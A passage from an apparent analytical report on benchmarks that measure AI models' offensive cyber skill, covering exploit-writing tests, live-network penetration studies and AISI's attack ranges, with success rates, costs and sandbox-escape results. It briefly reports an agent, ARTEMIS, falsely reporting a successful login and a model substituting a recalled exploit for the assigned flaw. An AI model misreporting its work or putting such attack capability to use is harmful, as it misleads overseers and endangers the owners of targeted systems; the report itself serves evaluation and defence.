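| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
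| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reaching the faulty code takes little skill, because the patch shows the model which lines to target. Many patches also include a test that exercises the flaw, which makes the second tier easier too. Lee and Brumley's statement that public models routinely trigger crashes is fair for the stronger models, but Claude Haiku 4.5 and MiniMax M2.7 triggered the flaw in only five or six of 41 cases.

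Five of the eight public models gained some control inside the sandbox, but only GPT-5.5 got out. It ran arbitrary code on just one flaw, and only when it worked in OpenAI's Codex instead of the plain scaffold that all the models shared. Escaping the sandbox was also the step where Mythos Preview failed most often. It got out on 21 of the 35 flaws where it had control inside, and then ran its own code on 18 of those 21.

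More turns would probably not have helped the public models much, since many runs stalled well before the limit. Changes to the scaffold had larger effects, but the same change could help one model and hurt another. When the researchers added automatic reminders, for example to submit partial work, GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended early with technical errors. Mythos Preview ran arbitrary code on 16 flaws instead of 18.

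The target in ExploitBench has the same defences as the real Chrome, so a model that reaches the top tier has beaten protections that people rely on every day. But it got in through a flaw that Chrome has since fixed, so anyone who has installed the update is safe from that attack. The test best represents the period between the release of a patch and its installation, when an attacker can read the patch to learn what it repairs.

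Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who uses such a flaw to run code on the deployed version of V8, even if the flaw is already public. Mythos Preview's runs cost $204 each on average, or about $1,400 for each flaw that it fully exploited (18 successes in 123 runs). The comparison makes the model look somewhat better than it is, because Lee and Brumley did not require attacks to work on slightly different versions of V8 or evade security software.

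The May 2026 results are already out of date. In the joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3, which probably used the same 41 flaws, the strongest models averaged 20 successes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement then reported a score of 100% on ExploitBench. Several models had already reached the faulty code on all 41 flaws in May, so OpenAI's claim that its model "saturates" the test suggests that it exploited all 41 to run arbitrary code.

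This is consistent with Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra failed against fully hardened targets. ExploitBench gives the model a known flaw and its patch, neither of which an attacker has when facing a hardened, up-to-date system.

### From a crash to a working attack

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the CyberGym team, starts where CyberGym stops. It gives the model an input that already triggers a flaw, and two hours to turn it into an attack that runs code without permission. To prove success, the model must retrieve a secret that only such an attack could reach. An AI judge then checks the record of the attempt to confirm that the model used the intended flaw, not an easier one or a published exploit. Of the 898 tasks, 520 are on ordinary programs, 185 on V8 and 193 on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

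According to Tech Jack Solutions, which collects published CyberGym scores, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on CyberGym, with one attempt at each of the benchmark's 1,507 tasks. The best score in the original CyberGym evaluation was 22.0%, by GPT-5 on a sample of 300 tasks. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview solved 157 of the 898 tasks, or 17.5%, and GPT-5.5 came second with 120.

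The difference is just as large on similar material. Mythos Preview could trigger around five in six of CyberGym's flaws. Most of ExploitGym's ordinary programs come from the CyberGym collection, but the model turned only 107 of their 520 flaws (21%) into attacks, even with standard defences switched off. When the researchers switched the defences on and repeated the tasks that the model had solved, it succeeded on 25, or about 5% of the 520.

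These percentages probably understate what the model could do. Some flaws may be impossible to exploit, and the researchers don't have a worked solution for every task, so the highest achievable score is unknown. Each model also had only one attempt per task. When the researchers extended the time limit to six hours, Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks at the end, while Claude Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes. However, the main results come from models with the companies' filters switched off, and GPT-5.5 made no progress with OpenAI's default filters on.

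The judge's decisions greatly affect the scores. Mythos Preview retrieved the secret in 226 tasks and GPT-5.5 in 210, so they were almost equally good at breaking in by any means. But the judge rejected 69 of Mythos Preview's successes and 90 of GPT-5.5's because they relied on a different flaw from the intended one. Counting only the intended flaw is better for comparing how well models exploit a particular flaw. Counting every success is arguably a better guide to the danger for an organisation running that old software, since an attacker can use any flaw that works. Old software tends to accumulate flaws that later versions have fixed, so this count is a poor guide to the danger for everyone else.

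Mythos Preview's success rates against the browser engine V8 differed widely between ExploitGym and ExploitBench, and neither is a general measure of how often the model can exploit V8. With defences on, it exploited 17 of ExploitGym's 185 V8 flaws (9%) and 18 of ExploitBench's 41 (44%). ExploitBench supplied the patch, allowed three runs and didn't have ExploitGym's two-hour limit. Its flaws may also have been easier to exploit. ExploitGym includes many crashes that an automated testing tool had found, and models had less success with those than with flaws reported by people.

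A model can also write an exploit that runs but doesn't work. In *PentestEval*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) divided attacks on web applications into stages and gave nine models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.7, the correct answer from one stage before testing them on the next. In the exploit-writing stage, 69% of the exploits ran without syntax errors, but only 26% achieved the intended effect.

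It is unclear whether the 26% is a share of all attempts or only of the code that ran. The paper's formula divides successes by all attempts, but the paper also reports a 95% success rate for one model's command-line exploits, only 1% of which ran. If the 26% is a share of all attempts, 62% of the code that ran failed to do its job. If it is a share of the code that ran, 74% of that code failed, and about 18% of all attempts worked (0.69 × 0.26).

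In nearly half of the failures, the models left out information that the exploit needed, even though they had a description and often an example to work from. In about a third, they changed or removed unusual characters that were essential to the attack, apparently because the characters looked like mistakes.

The models were also weak at planning. A simple pipeline built on GPT-4o completed 31% of whole attacks by itself, but 67% when Yang and colleagues gave it the experts' judgement of which flaw to attack next. These models are now old, and the results for Mythos Preview suggest that newer ones would do much better.

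Chen and colleagues used a less strict standard of success. They asked 17 models to write exploits for published vulnerabilities and had another model grade the text on eight criteria, without running the code. By this report's definitions, that is a knowledge test, even though the answers are programs. They then trained a small model on good examples, which improved its grades by more than 42.5%. PentestEval's results give reason to doubt that the trained model's exploits would have worked correspondingly more often.

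### How much could be memory

CTFusion showed that memorised solutions inflate scores on capture-the-flag exercises, but the evidence for real vulnerabilities is more mixed. Wang, Shi and colleagues compared how four models did on CyberGym flaws published before and after their training data ended. If the models were relying on memory, they should have done worse on the newer flaws. Claude 3.7 Sonnet triggered 11.9% of the older flaws and 12.5% of the newer ones. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, scored 7.7% and 8.0%, and o4-mini scored 2.4% and 2.8%. GPT-4.1 fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

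This is only weak evidence that memory doesn't matter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was tested on only 88 newer flaws, and its 11 successes are compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 21%. Memory could therefore have raised its score on the older flaws by several points without showing up in the comparison. The models were also far weaker than those that now score above 80%. CyberGym's collection ends in April 2025, so it has no newer flaws for testing a model whose training data extends past that date.

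ExploitBench makes it difficult for a model to succeed by copying. Published exploits often contain fixed values that suit one run of a program, so Lee and Brumley's checks run each submission three times and change those values each time. In the main runs, 429 submissions contained such fixed values, and none earned credit for them. A model could still remember the general approach and work out the details afresh, which is what Lee and Brumley saw in the more successful attempts. They don't claim to have ruled out memorisation altogether.

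Contamination may also get worse over time. Lee and Brumley have published the ExploitBench tasks and the full records of what the public models did, and a company could train later models on them, deliberately or not. This is another reason to be careful with GPT-6 Astra's 100% score, although there's no evidence that Astra was trained on this material.

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether a model remembered an exploit or worked it out. A hospital running an application with a vulnerability made public in 2024 is at risk either way. Contamination misleads evaluators when they use scores on old vulnerabilities to predict how a model would do against new ones. They can reduce the problem by choosing vulnerabilities published after the model's training ended, or by testing software that was up to date on a recorded date, as in FrontierCyber's dated snapshots.

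A few results from these tests can't be explained by memory of the flaw. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.4 exploited a V8 flaw that became known only in October 2025, after the model's training data ended. The attack failed once the researchers switched the defences back on. In CyberGym, GPT-4.1 triggered 5 of 142 flaws published after its training ended, without being given any description of them. Wang, Shi and colleagues also ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on the latest versions of 431 projects, with no particular flaw to look for. The two models found 25 vulnerabilities that nobody had reported. GPT-5 found 22 of them and GPT-4.1 found 7, including 4 that both models found.

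## Tests on current systems with no planted flaw

Searching current software for unreported flaws, as GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 did, is a poor way to compare models. Maintainers fix the flaws the first model finds, so the next model has to search different software. The results also depend on which programs the researchers pick, and on luck. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark that keeps real, current systems as targets and holds as many other conditions constant as possible.

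### Repeating a test while the software changes

In one FrontierCyber challenge, the model must write a spreadsheet file that makes a widely used program read memory it should not access. Nobody has planted a flaw in the program, and Irregular does not know beforehand what a solution would look like. Other challenges use databases, browsers, routers and physical phones, with their normal defences left on where the set-up allows.

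Irregular fixes the objective, such as reading a protected file or running code on a server. It also fixes the starting conditions, including the model's tools, passwords, information about the target, and token or time limit. The model can take any route to the objective, and it proves success by recovering a hidden flag, as in a capture-the-flag exercise.

When evaluators plant a flaw, they know that the task is possible and roughly how hard it is. FrontierCyber has no planted flaws, so its evaluators lack this information. If a model fails, there may have been nothing to find, and nobody knows the highest possible score. Irregular therefore predicts each challenge's difficulty from clues such as the software's programming language, how closely experts have examined it, how many flaws it has had, and how many steps an attack would probably need. For a phone, Irregular takes the difficulty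 score of the most similar software and multiplies it to account for how the attacker gets in, the objective and the phone's settings. It then sorts the challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite bands.

Irregular also looks for partial progress. For example, a browser on a phone has no legitimate way to learn which other apps are installed, so the testers install an app with a distinctive name. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past one of the browser's restrictions, even if it never reaches the objective. Tracking partial progress helps distinguish weaker models that would otherwise all score zero. GLM-5.2 solved no FrontierCyber challenges, but Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that it did relevant work, such as inspecting source code, building its own tools and testing what it had permission to do.

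The difficulty of a challenge built on a real system can change over time. A patch from the system's maker can make it harder, and the publication of a flaw makes it easier. Irregular therefore uses dated snapshots, which record the set of challenges, the software versions, the starting conditions and the scoring rules. Even so, Irregular warns against comparing one model's run in June with another's in September on the same snapshot. The software would be identical, but a flaw that nobody knew about in June might have a public explanation by September.

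Most challenges use the latest version of the software, but some deliberately use an old version with a published flaw. Irregular marks these separately because they test whether a model can exploit a known flaw rather than discover one.

A model's success rate can change considerably with the test conditions. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, or 10%. When Irregular later compared Sol with GPT-6 Astra, Sol solved 34 of 226, or 15%. The set of challenges had grown, some flaws may have become public, and the scaffold may have changed. Astra solved 86 of the same 226 challenges, or 38%, about two and a half times Sol's rate in that comparison. Comparing Astra's score with Sol's first result would instead suggest a roughly fourfold increase.

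### What GPT-6 Astra could do

The table shows Irregular's results for the two models by predicted difficulty.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 15% (34) | 38% (86) |

Astra's 86 solutions do not amount to 86 new vulnerabilities, because some challenges allow the model to exploit a known flaw. Irregular also builds challenges by combining systems with objectives, so the model might use a single flaw in a database to solve several challenges.

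Astra and Sol both did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and Sol's success rate also rose slightly from Easy to Medium. Chance may explain some of this. If there were 100 challenges in each band, a nine-point difference like Astra's would not be unusual. But the predictions did not separate Medium from Hard very well, and for Sol they hardly separated Easy from either. Some of the clues may describe what is difficult for people rather than for models. For instance, a large body of old code that few experts have had the patience to read might be much less of an obstacle to a model.

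This makes it harder to use FrontierCyber as Irregular intends, to find the highest level of difficulty a model can reach. Irregular expects individual predictions to be wrong and corrects them after seeing how models solve the challenges. Until Irregular has corrected them, Astra's 39% on Hard challenges is better evidence that Astra can break into a variety of current systems than that it has reached a particular level of skill.

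The zero on Elite challenges is also weaker evidence than it looks, because there can't be many of them. If the percentages are shares of challenges solved, close to 200 of the 226 challenges were in the three lower bands, since Sol solved 34 in total and no more than about 17% in any band. That leaves at most about 30 for Elite. A model with a one-in-ten chance of solving each of 30 challenges would still fail them all about 4% of the time, so the result makes a high success rate very unlikely but doesn't rule out an occasional success.

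Astra found several zero-days that Sol had missed. One was in a widely used open-source database and let an attacker who could reach the server over a network run commands on it. The attack worked on the latest release. Another let a phone app with permission to read text messages also change or delete them.

Astra found a third zero-day in a common browser's JavaScript engine and used it to run its own code. However, Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox, which normally confines a web page's code to a restricted process. On an ordinary computer, an attacker would need a second flaw to escape the sandbox. The result is good evidence that Astra can find and exploit a new flaw in a heavily studied program, but the exploit was not a complete attack on a browser.

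A current system can also have a flaw that is already publicly visible. In the earlier evaluation, Irregular asked Sol to escape from a sandboxed program. Sol read the project's public code and noticed a fix that the developers had added 55 minutes before the test began. It worked out which flaw the fix addressed and attacked the installed version, which did not have the fix yet. Sol recovered the flag five hours after the fix appeared, and the developers released the corrected version four days later. The target was fully up to date, but the public fix gave Sol the same kind of help that a model gets when it receives a patch in ExploitBench.

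Irregular carried out both evaluations with OpenAI, which it thanks in its reports for its commitment to testing. According to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), Irregular also works closely with Anthropic and with governments. Working with developers lets Irregular test models thoroughly and without the safeguards of the public versions, but it also gives Irregular a reason to stay on good terms with them. Outsiders can't easily check the individual solutions, because Irregular withholds technical details of flaws that may still be unfixed. The makers of the affected products will be able to confirm the flaws as they receive reports of them, but not the failures or the overall success rates.

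### Disagreement about hardened targets

Astra failed against Irregular's fully hardened targets, but Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in tests by OpenAI's own experts, it found new flaws in a hardened browser and combined them to escape the sandbox and run commands on the underlying computer. It also found several flaws in a hardened operating system and used them to go from an ordinary account to full control.

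Both reports can be true. The targets probably differed, and the time, the tools and the amount of help from the experts may have differed too. Neither company has described its hardened targets in enough detail for outsiders to compare them. If OpenAI's account is accurate, Astra can defeat at least some hardened systems, and its failures in Irregular's tests show only that it can't do so reliably under all conditions.

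It is less clear that these two successes meet OpenAI's definition of its Critical threshold. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model can qualify by carrying out a new kind of attack when given only a goal, or by developing working zero-day exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". The two successes involved one browser and one operating system, which is not many, although OpenAI also considered automated tests and Irregular's findings. The system card's summary describes Astra as working "without a person guiding each step", which is a weaker condition than no human intervention. A month before the release, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) had said only that the company could not rule out the Critical level.

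OpenAI also tried to separate Astra's skill from its memory. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was partly suspect, because in one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI built a version of the test from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. On this version, Astra still ran its own code far more often than Sol did. It also discovered two zero-days and used them in its attacks, which is hard to explain by memory.

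### Professionals and AI agents on a live network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave ten security professionals and several AI agents access to a large university's live computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines. All of them started with the access of an ordinary student. Each professional received $2,000 and had up to ten hours of active work.

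All ten testers found at least one critical flaw that gave them control of a system or administrator access, so if an agent finds little, that is evidence that it is weak. Together, the professionals found 49 different vulnerabilities. Most appeared in only one or two people's reports, so no tester came close to finding them all.

The researchers built a scaffold called ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns work to other models and a separate component checks their findings. They ran it in two configurations, one using only GPT-5 and the other using a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each submitted 11 findings. The mixed version had 9 valid findings and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. The GPT-5 version had 6 and beat five of the professionals.

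Lin and colleagues awarded points for the severity of each flaw and for how hard it was to find and exploit. For the second part, they used

- D + E if the participant exploited the flaw
- D − 0.2 × E if the participant only confirmed that it was there

where D is the difficulty of finding the flaw and E is the difficulty of exploiting it. Severity added between 1 and 8 points. Suppose that a critical flaw has a D of 5 and an E of 5. Someone who exploits it gets 5 + 5 + 8 = 18 points, and someone who only confirms it gets 5 − 1 + 8 = 12. One odd consequence is that a person who stops at confirmation loses more points when the flaw is harder to exploit. But the mixed version of ARTEMIS would have come second on severity alone and third on difficulty alone, so its high position does not depend much on the formula.

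According to the study's summary, some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The $18 version used GPT-5. The version that came second cost $59 an hour. Neither ARTEMIS figure includes the cost of the researcher who watched the agents at all times in case they did damage.

The choice of scaffold mattered far more on the live network than on capture-the-flag exercises. On Cybench, GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the tasks with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with an older scaffold called CyAgent, a difference the researchers attributed to chance. On the university network, GPT-5 scored 53.2 points with ARTEMIS and 19.4 with CyAgent, which finished last. Each was a single run, so the scores could easily have been different. Still, CyAgent stopped in under two hours, while ARTEMIS kept going for the full ten hours that counted. An evaluator choosing a scaffold by its Cybench score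 would have had no reason to prefer ARTEMIS, and with CyAgent would have badly underestimated what GPT-5 could do on a real network.

The agents made mistakes that people would have noticed at once. ARTEMIS reported that a default password had worked when the website had only sent it back to the login page. It also had trouble with graphical interfaces and missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found by using one. But both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that none of the professionals got into, because modern browsers would not open the server's web page and ARTEMIS did not need a browser.

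The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved some actions they would normally have blocked, so the results overstate what the agents and the professionals could have done against active defenders. The results may also understate what was possible with more time, since most professional tests last one or two weeks. Nobody can repeat the experiment exactly, because the university fixed the flaws before Lin and colleagues published the study. The models tested are now more than a year old, and a current model would probably do considerably better.

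### Finding a flaw and using it

Lin and colleagues tested whether ARTEMIS had missed flaws that people found because it failed to notice them or because it could not do the technical work. They reran the GPT-5 version on four of these flaws with five levels of hints, from a detailed description down to just the name of the machine. It found each flaw at least once, and the researchers concluded that its main difficulty was recognising flaws, not the technical work.

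The evidence for this is fairly thin. ARTEMIS found the flaw in only 8 of the 20 trials, with one attempt at each hint level. It found one of the four flaws when told only which machine to look at, but missed the same flaw when given the most detailed hints.

ExploitGym gave the opposite impression, since models that could trigger most flaws in a similar collection turned few of them into attacks. The difference probably comes from the type of flaw. The university's weaknesses included default passwords and outdated servers, which are easy to exploit once found. A memory error in a browser or an operating system may take much longer to exploit than to find.

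Some flaws can't be used at all. Irregular points out that an organisation may have set up the software so that the faulty code never runs, or an attacker may have no way to send anything to it. An attacker may also be able to reach a flaw but gain nothing valuable from it. A count of the flaws a model has found is therefore an upper limit on how many would help an attacker, and is often well above the actual number.

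*When AI Leaves the Lab*, from the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, describes a scan of the British government's own public code. The centre is a partnership between the NCSC and the government's science and technology department. In weekly sessions over a month, teams from nine government organisations used leading models to look for weaknesses. They reported 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding.

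Some of the 407 were serious, including one that would have let an outsider run code on a system that helped to maintain an important government service. Others were already known, and the organisations had other protections against them. The centre doesn't say how many an attacker could have exploited. The cost of each usable flaw must be higher than £32, even before adding the wages of the people who checked the results. In one team, a person checked every line that the agents had flagged. The organisations fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

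The centre concluded that agents produce possible findings much faster than people can check them. It also thought that how teams organised the work mattered more than which model they used. If so, the scan is better evidence of what an organisation can do with a good process and any strong model than of what a particular model can do.

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* makes a more direct comparison between finding flaws and using them. It describes a two-week exercise on a staging copy of AISI's own cloud platform, with the same defences as the real one but no real data. The exercise used three methods. In the first, a model read the source code and reported anything that looked dangerous. In the second, an autonomous agent started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach data it shouldn't have been able to see. In the third, a security researcher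 directed the model and approved each action.

Having the model read the code produced the most reports of high or critical severity, but an experienced engineer found that many of the issues were less serious than reported or could not be exploited. Some were choices that AISI had made deliberately. This method took the most human time because someone had to sort through the reports, although it had looked like the cheapest.

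The other two methods both found a previously unknown weakness that let an ordinary user get into other people's work. Exploiting it took five steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the whole attack for less than £150 in tokens. Much of the checking happened during the attempted attack itself, because a model that reaches the forbidden data has shown that the weakness is real.

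An attacker would also have to avoid being noticed. During the exercise, a basic commercial alert system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, but a more advanced one picked up some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain other users' access. Irregular says it could add this requirement to FrontierCyber by failing a model that sets off an alarm.

OpenAI has since released a more specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of approved customers. Its announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber* (5 November 2026), describes the model as a tool for finding flaws and confirming that they are exploitable. According to company figures reported in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), the model reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in Linux and wrote working exploits for 948 (55%). GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 166 with the same scaffold.

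GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 new vulnerabilities in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity. OpenAI reported evidence and repeatable tests for these, but not complete attacks. This is strong evidence that the model can find serious flaws in a current, closely studied program, and Mozilla's ratings mean that the evidence doesn't come only from OpenAI. The Linux result is better evidence that the model can exploit flaws, but reproducing a vulnerability suggests that somebody had already found it. Neither result shows how often GPT-6 Cyber can find a new flaw in a fully defended system and then use it to break in.

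## Simulated networks and multi-stage attacks

An attacker with a working exploit for one program still has most of the work ahead. They must find out what else is on the network, move from the first machine to the ones they care about, and gain administrator privileges along the way. Evaluators use simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether a model can do all of this in a single attempt.

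### What a chain of steps adds

In an isolated exercise, the evaluators have picked the target, and the model is finished as soon as it has the flag. On a range, the model has to decide which of many machines to attack and in what order. It also has to keep track of what it has found, since a password found in the first hour may not be useful until the tenth. And it has to recover from its mistakes. If it wrongly concludes that it has taken over a machine, it may waste hours on plans that depend on that machine.

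Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* introduces a set of multi-stage tests and reports that models commonly do well on single tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but fail when they have to put those tasks in sequence or fix their own errors.

Long attacks are difficult partly because the chance of failure accumulates with each step. If a model succeeds at 90% of steps, and the steps are independent, it will complete all 32 steps of the AI Security Institute's range "The Last Ones" in about 3% of its attempts (0.9^32). At 97% per step, it will complete them in about 38% (0.97^32). If the model succeeds only 90% of the time but can try each step twice, it fails a step only when both tries fail, which happens 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so it completes the range in about 72% of its attempts (0.99^32). A model that notices its failures and tries again can therefore do better than one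 that makes fewer mistakes but doesn't retry.

Real attacks violate the assumption of independence in several ways. For example, a model that doesn't understand how a piece of software works will probably fail on the second try for the same reason it failed on the first. If second tries never help, the 72% drops back to 3%.

Steps also differ in difficulty. Suppose a model always succeeds at 31 of the 32 steps and has a 30% chance of succeeding at the remaining one. It would complete 30% of its attempts, even though its average success rate per step is nearly 98%. If every step had that average rate, it would complete 49%.

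Failures can also cluster in particular runs, which makes complete attacks more common. Suppose a model picks a good approach in half of its runs and succeeds at 99% of the steps, but picks a bad approach in the other half and succeeds at 81%. Its average is still 90% per step, but it completes about 36% of its runs instead of 3%. Evaluators therefore have to run the whole chain, because a model's average success rate on single steps is not enough to predict how often it will complete an attack.

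### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and must go from exploring it to taking it over completely. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never completed the attack.

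Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten runs, which account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps. The other seven runs averaged about 18 steps, so a typical unfinished run got a little over halfway. The overall average of 22 steps doesn't show whether the model ever took over the network, because ten runs that all stopped at step 22 would have the same average.

The average is still useful for comparing weaker models, which would all score zero if only complete attacks counted. It is less useful for judging how dangerous a model is, because the steps differ in difficulty and in value to an attacker. Going from step 5 to step 10 adds as much to the average as going from step 27 to step 32, but only the second completes the takeover.

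Mythos Preview's results also fit poorly with the simple model of equally hard, independent steps. To complete 30% of its runs under that model, it would need to succeed at each step about 96.3% of the time. Its unfinished runs would stop after about 12 steps on average, but they lasted about 18. This suggests that the early steps were easier and that Mythos Preview tended to get stuck at a few harder ones later, although there were only seven unfinished runs.

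Other models also got stuck at particular points. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model released in June 2026, kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell why from the step counts. The model may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step, or it may have lost track of a long operation. Starting it afresh at step 12 would help tell these explanations apart. If it then continued easily, step 11 was the problem, but if it soon stalled again, it probably had a more general weakness.

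GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the best closed models on AISI's isolated tasks and nearly seven months behind on The Last Ones, one of its ranges. This is some evidence that the ability to complete long operations develops later than the individual skills they require. AISI considers the range comparison weaker because it has many isolated tasks but only a few ranges.

Its second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but it got stuck in the part of the network with ordinary office systems, so the test showed almost nothing about how well it could attack industrial equipment. This is a general problem with long attack chains, because a model that fails early never attempts the later steps.

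AISI later received a version of Mythos Preview saved further into its development. AISI reported that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, making it the first model to complete both. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

The rise from three to six complete runs could easily be luck. If the nine successes had fallen at random among the 20 runs, the newer version would have had six or more of them about 18% of the time. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, and that makes a real improvement more likely. Under the simple model, raising the success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% would double the completion rate from 30% to 60%. A small improvement between versions could therefore lead to many more complete attacks, so a result for one checkpoint may be out of date by the time the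 company releases the model.

Both GPT-5.5 and the newer Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on AISI's isolated tasks, which include six that AISI expects to take a human expert at least eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth once AISI lifted its limit on tokens. Yet on The Last Ones, the two models failed in 40% and 70% of their attempts.

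Length may explain part of this difference, since AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a person about 20 hours, compared with 12 for the longest isolated task. These estimates are uncertain because people have attempted only some of the long tasks. Even so, someone who had seen only the isolated scores would have expected both models to do much better on the range.

By the summer of 2026, according to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 were getting nearly to the end of The Last Ones. AISI could no longer learn much from the range about the difference between the strongest models.

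### How much a model may spend

A model on a range uses tokens whenever it reads the output of a command, reasons about it or writes another command. On The Last Ones, models kept completing more steps as they used more tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens. AISI has found that recent models gain more from a large token budget than older ones do.

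If a model reaches the token limit having made no progress for the last 50 million tokens, more tokens would probably not help. But if it was still completing steps, the run shows how far it can get with that many tokens and very little about whether it could have finished with more. In some of its unfinished runs, Mythos Preview was still completing steps, so its success rate of 3 in 10 probably understates what it could have done for an attacker with more money.

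The results for older models are less certain because AISI tested them less with large token budgets. It gave Claude Opus 4.5 15 runs of up to 10 million tokens but only 5 of up to 100 million, and it never ran GPT-4o beyond 10 million. Some of the improvement between generations may therefore come from AISI giving newer models larger budgets, though comparing models at the same number of tokens avoids this problem.

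These runs cost little by the standards of organised crime. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. An attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run.

Whether those 70 runs would help an attacker depends on why the model fails. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 runs, and the runs are independent, an attacker who tries five times has an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7^5). But if the model always gets stuck at the same step, all 70 runs will fail. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was behind the best models of its time, so DeepSeek's low price was probably not much use for an attack of this length.

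Repeating an attack is also much easier on a range than on a real network. Evaluators restore the range to its original state after each run, so the second attempt is as likely to work as the first. A company that notices a failed attack can change its passwords, repair the weakness and watch for the attacker to return.

### Zero Energy

For its next major test, "Zero Energy", AISI tried to build a network that a competent organisation might consider secure, and this time it left no deliberate way in. The range represents the internal network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Over five months, AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the NCSC reviewed the design.

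The network described by Zorz (2026) in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* had three separately managed parts, for corporate systems, administration and research. Administrators had to use a dedicated workstation for sensitive work, and internal traffic was signed or encrypted. The network also ran endpoint protection, software that looks for and blocks malicious activity on a machine. The model started on a computer connected to the network but had no username or password for the company's systems. AISI told it only its objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research section's Windows machines. Recovering a secret belonging to the main administrator account counted as proof of success.

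AISI tested three OpenAI models. GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of a fault in AISI's infrastructure, so the table omits it.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which makes a low success rate very unlikely but doesn't prove that it would always succeed. If its true rate were 78%, it would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5% of the time. The older Astra model did almost as well, so only speed and cost distinguish the two on this range. GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast and cost about 60% less. Its median run used 73 million tokens, which would have fitted within the limit AISI set for The Last Ones.

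Sol's failures show that Zero Energy was considerably harder than The Last Ones, which Sol could nearly complete, but they don't rule out that Sol could have solved it. Thesis9 reports that AISI thinks Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. AISI also says it can't quantify how much harder the new range is.

Many news reports gave the time of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes, about a third of its median time, and cost an estimated $50. Some compared the five hours with the five months AISI had spent on the range, but Thesis9 points out that those months went into building a network, so the comparison does not show how long a human attacker would need. The result still surprised AISI, whose chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’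 the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

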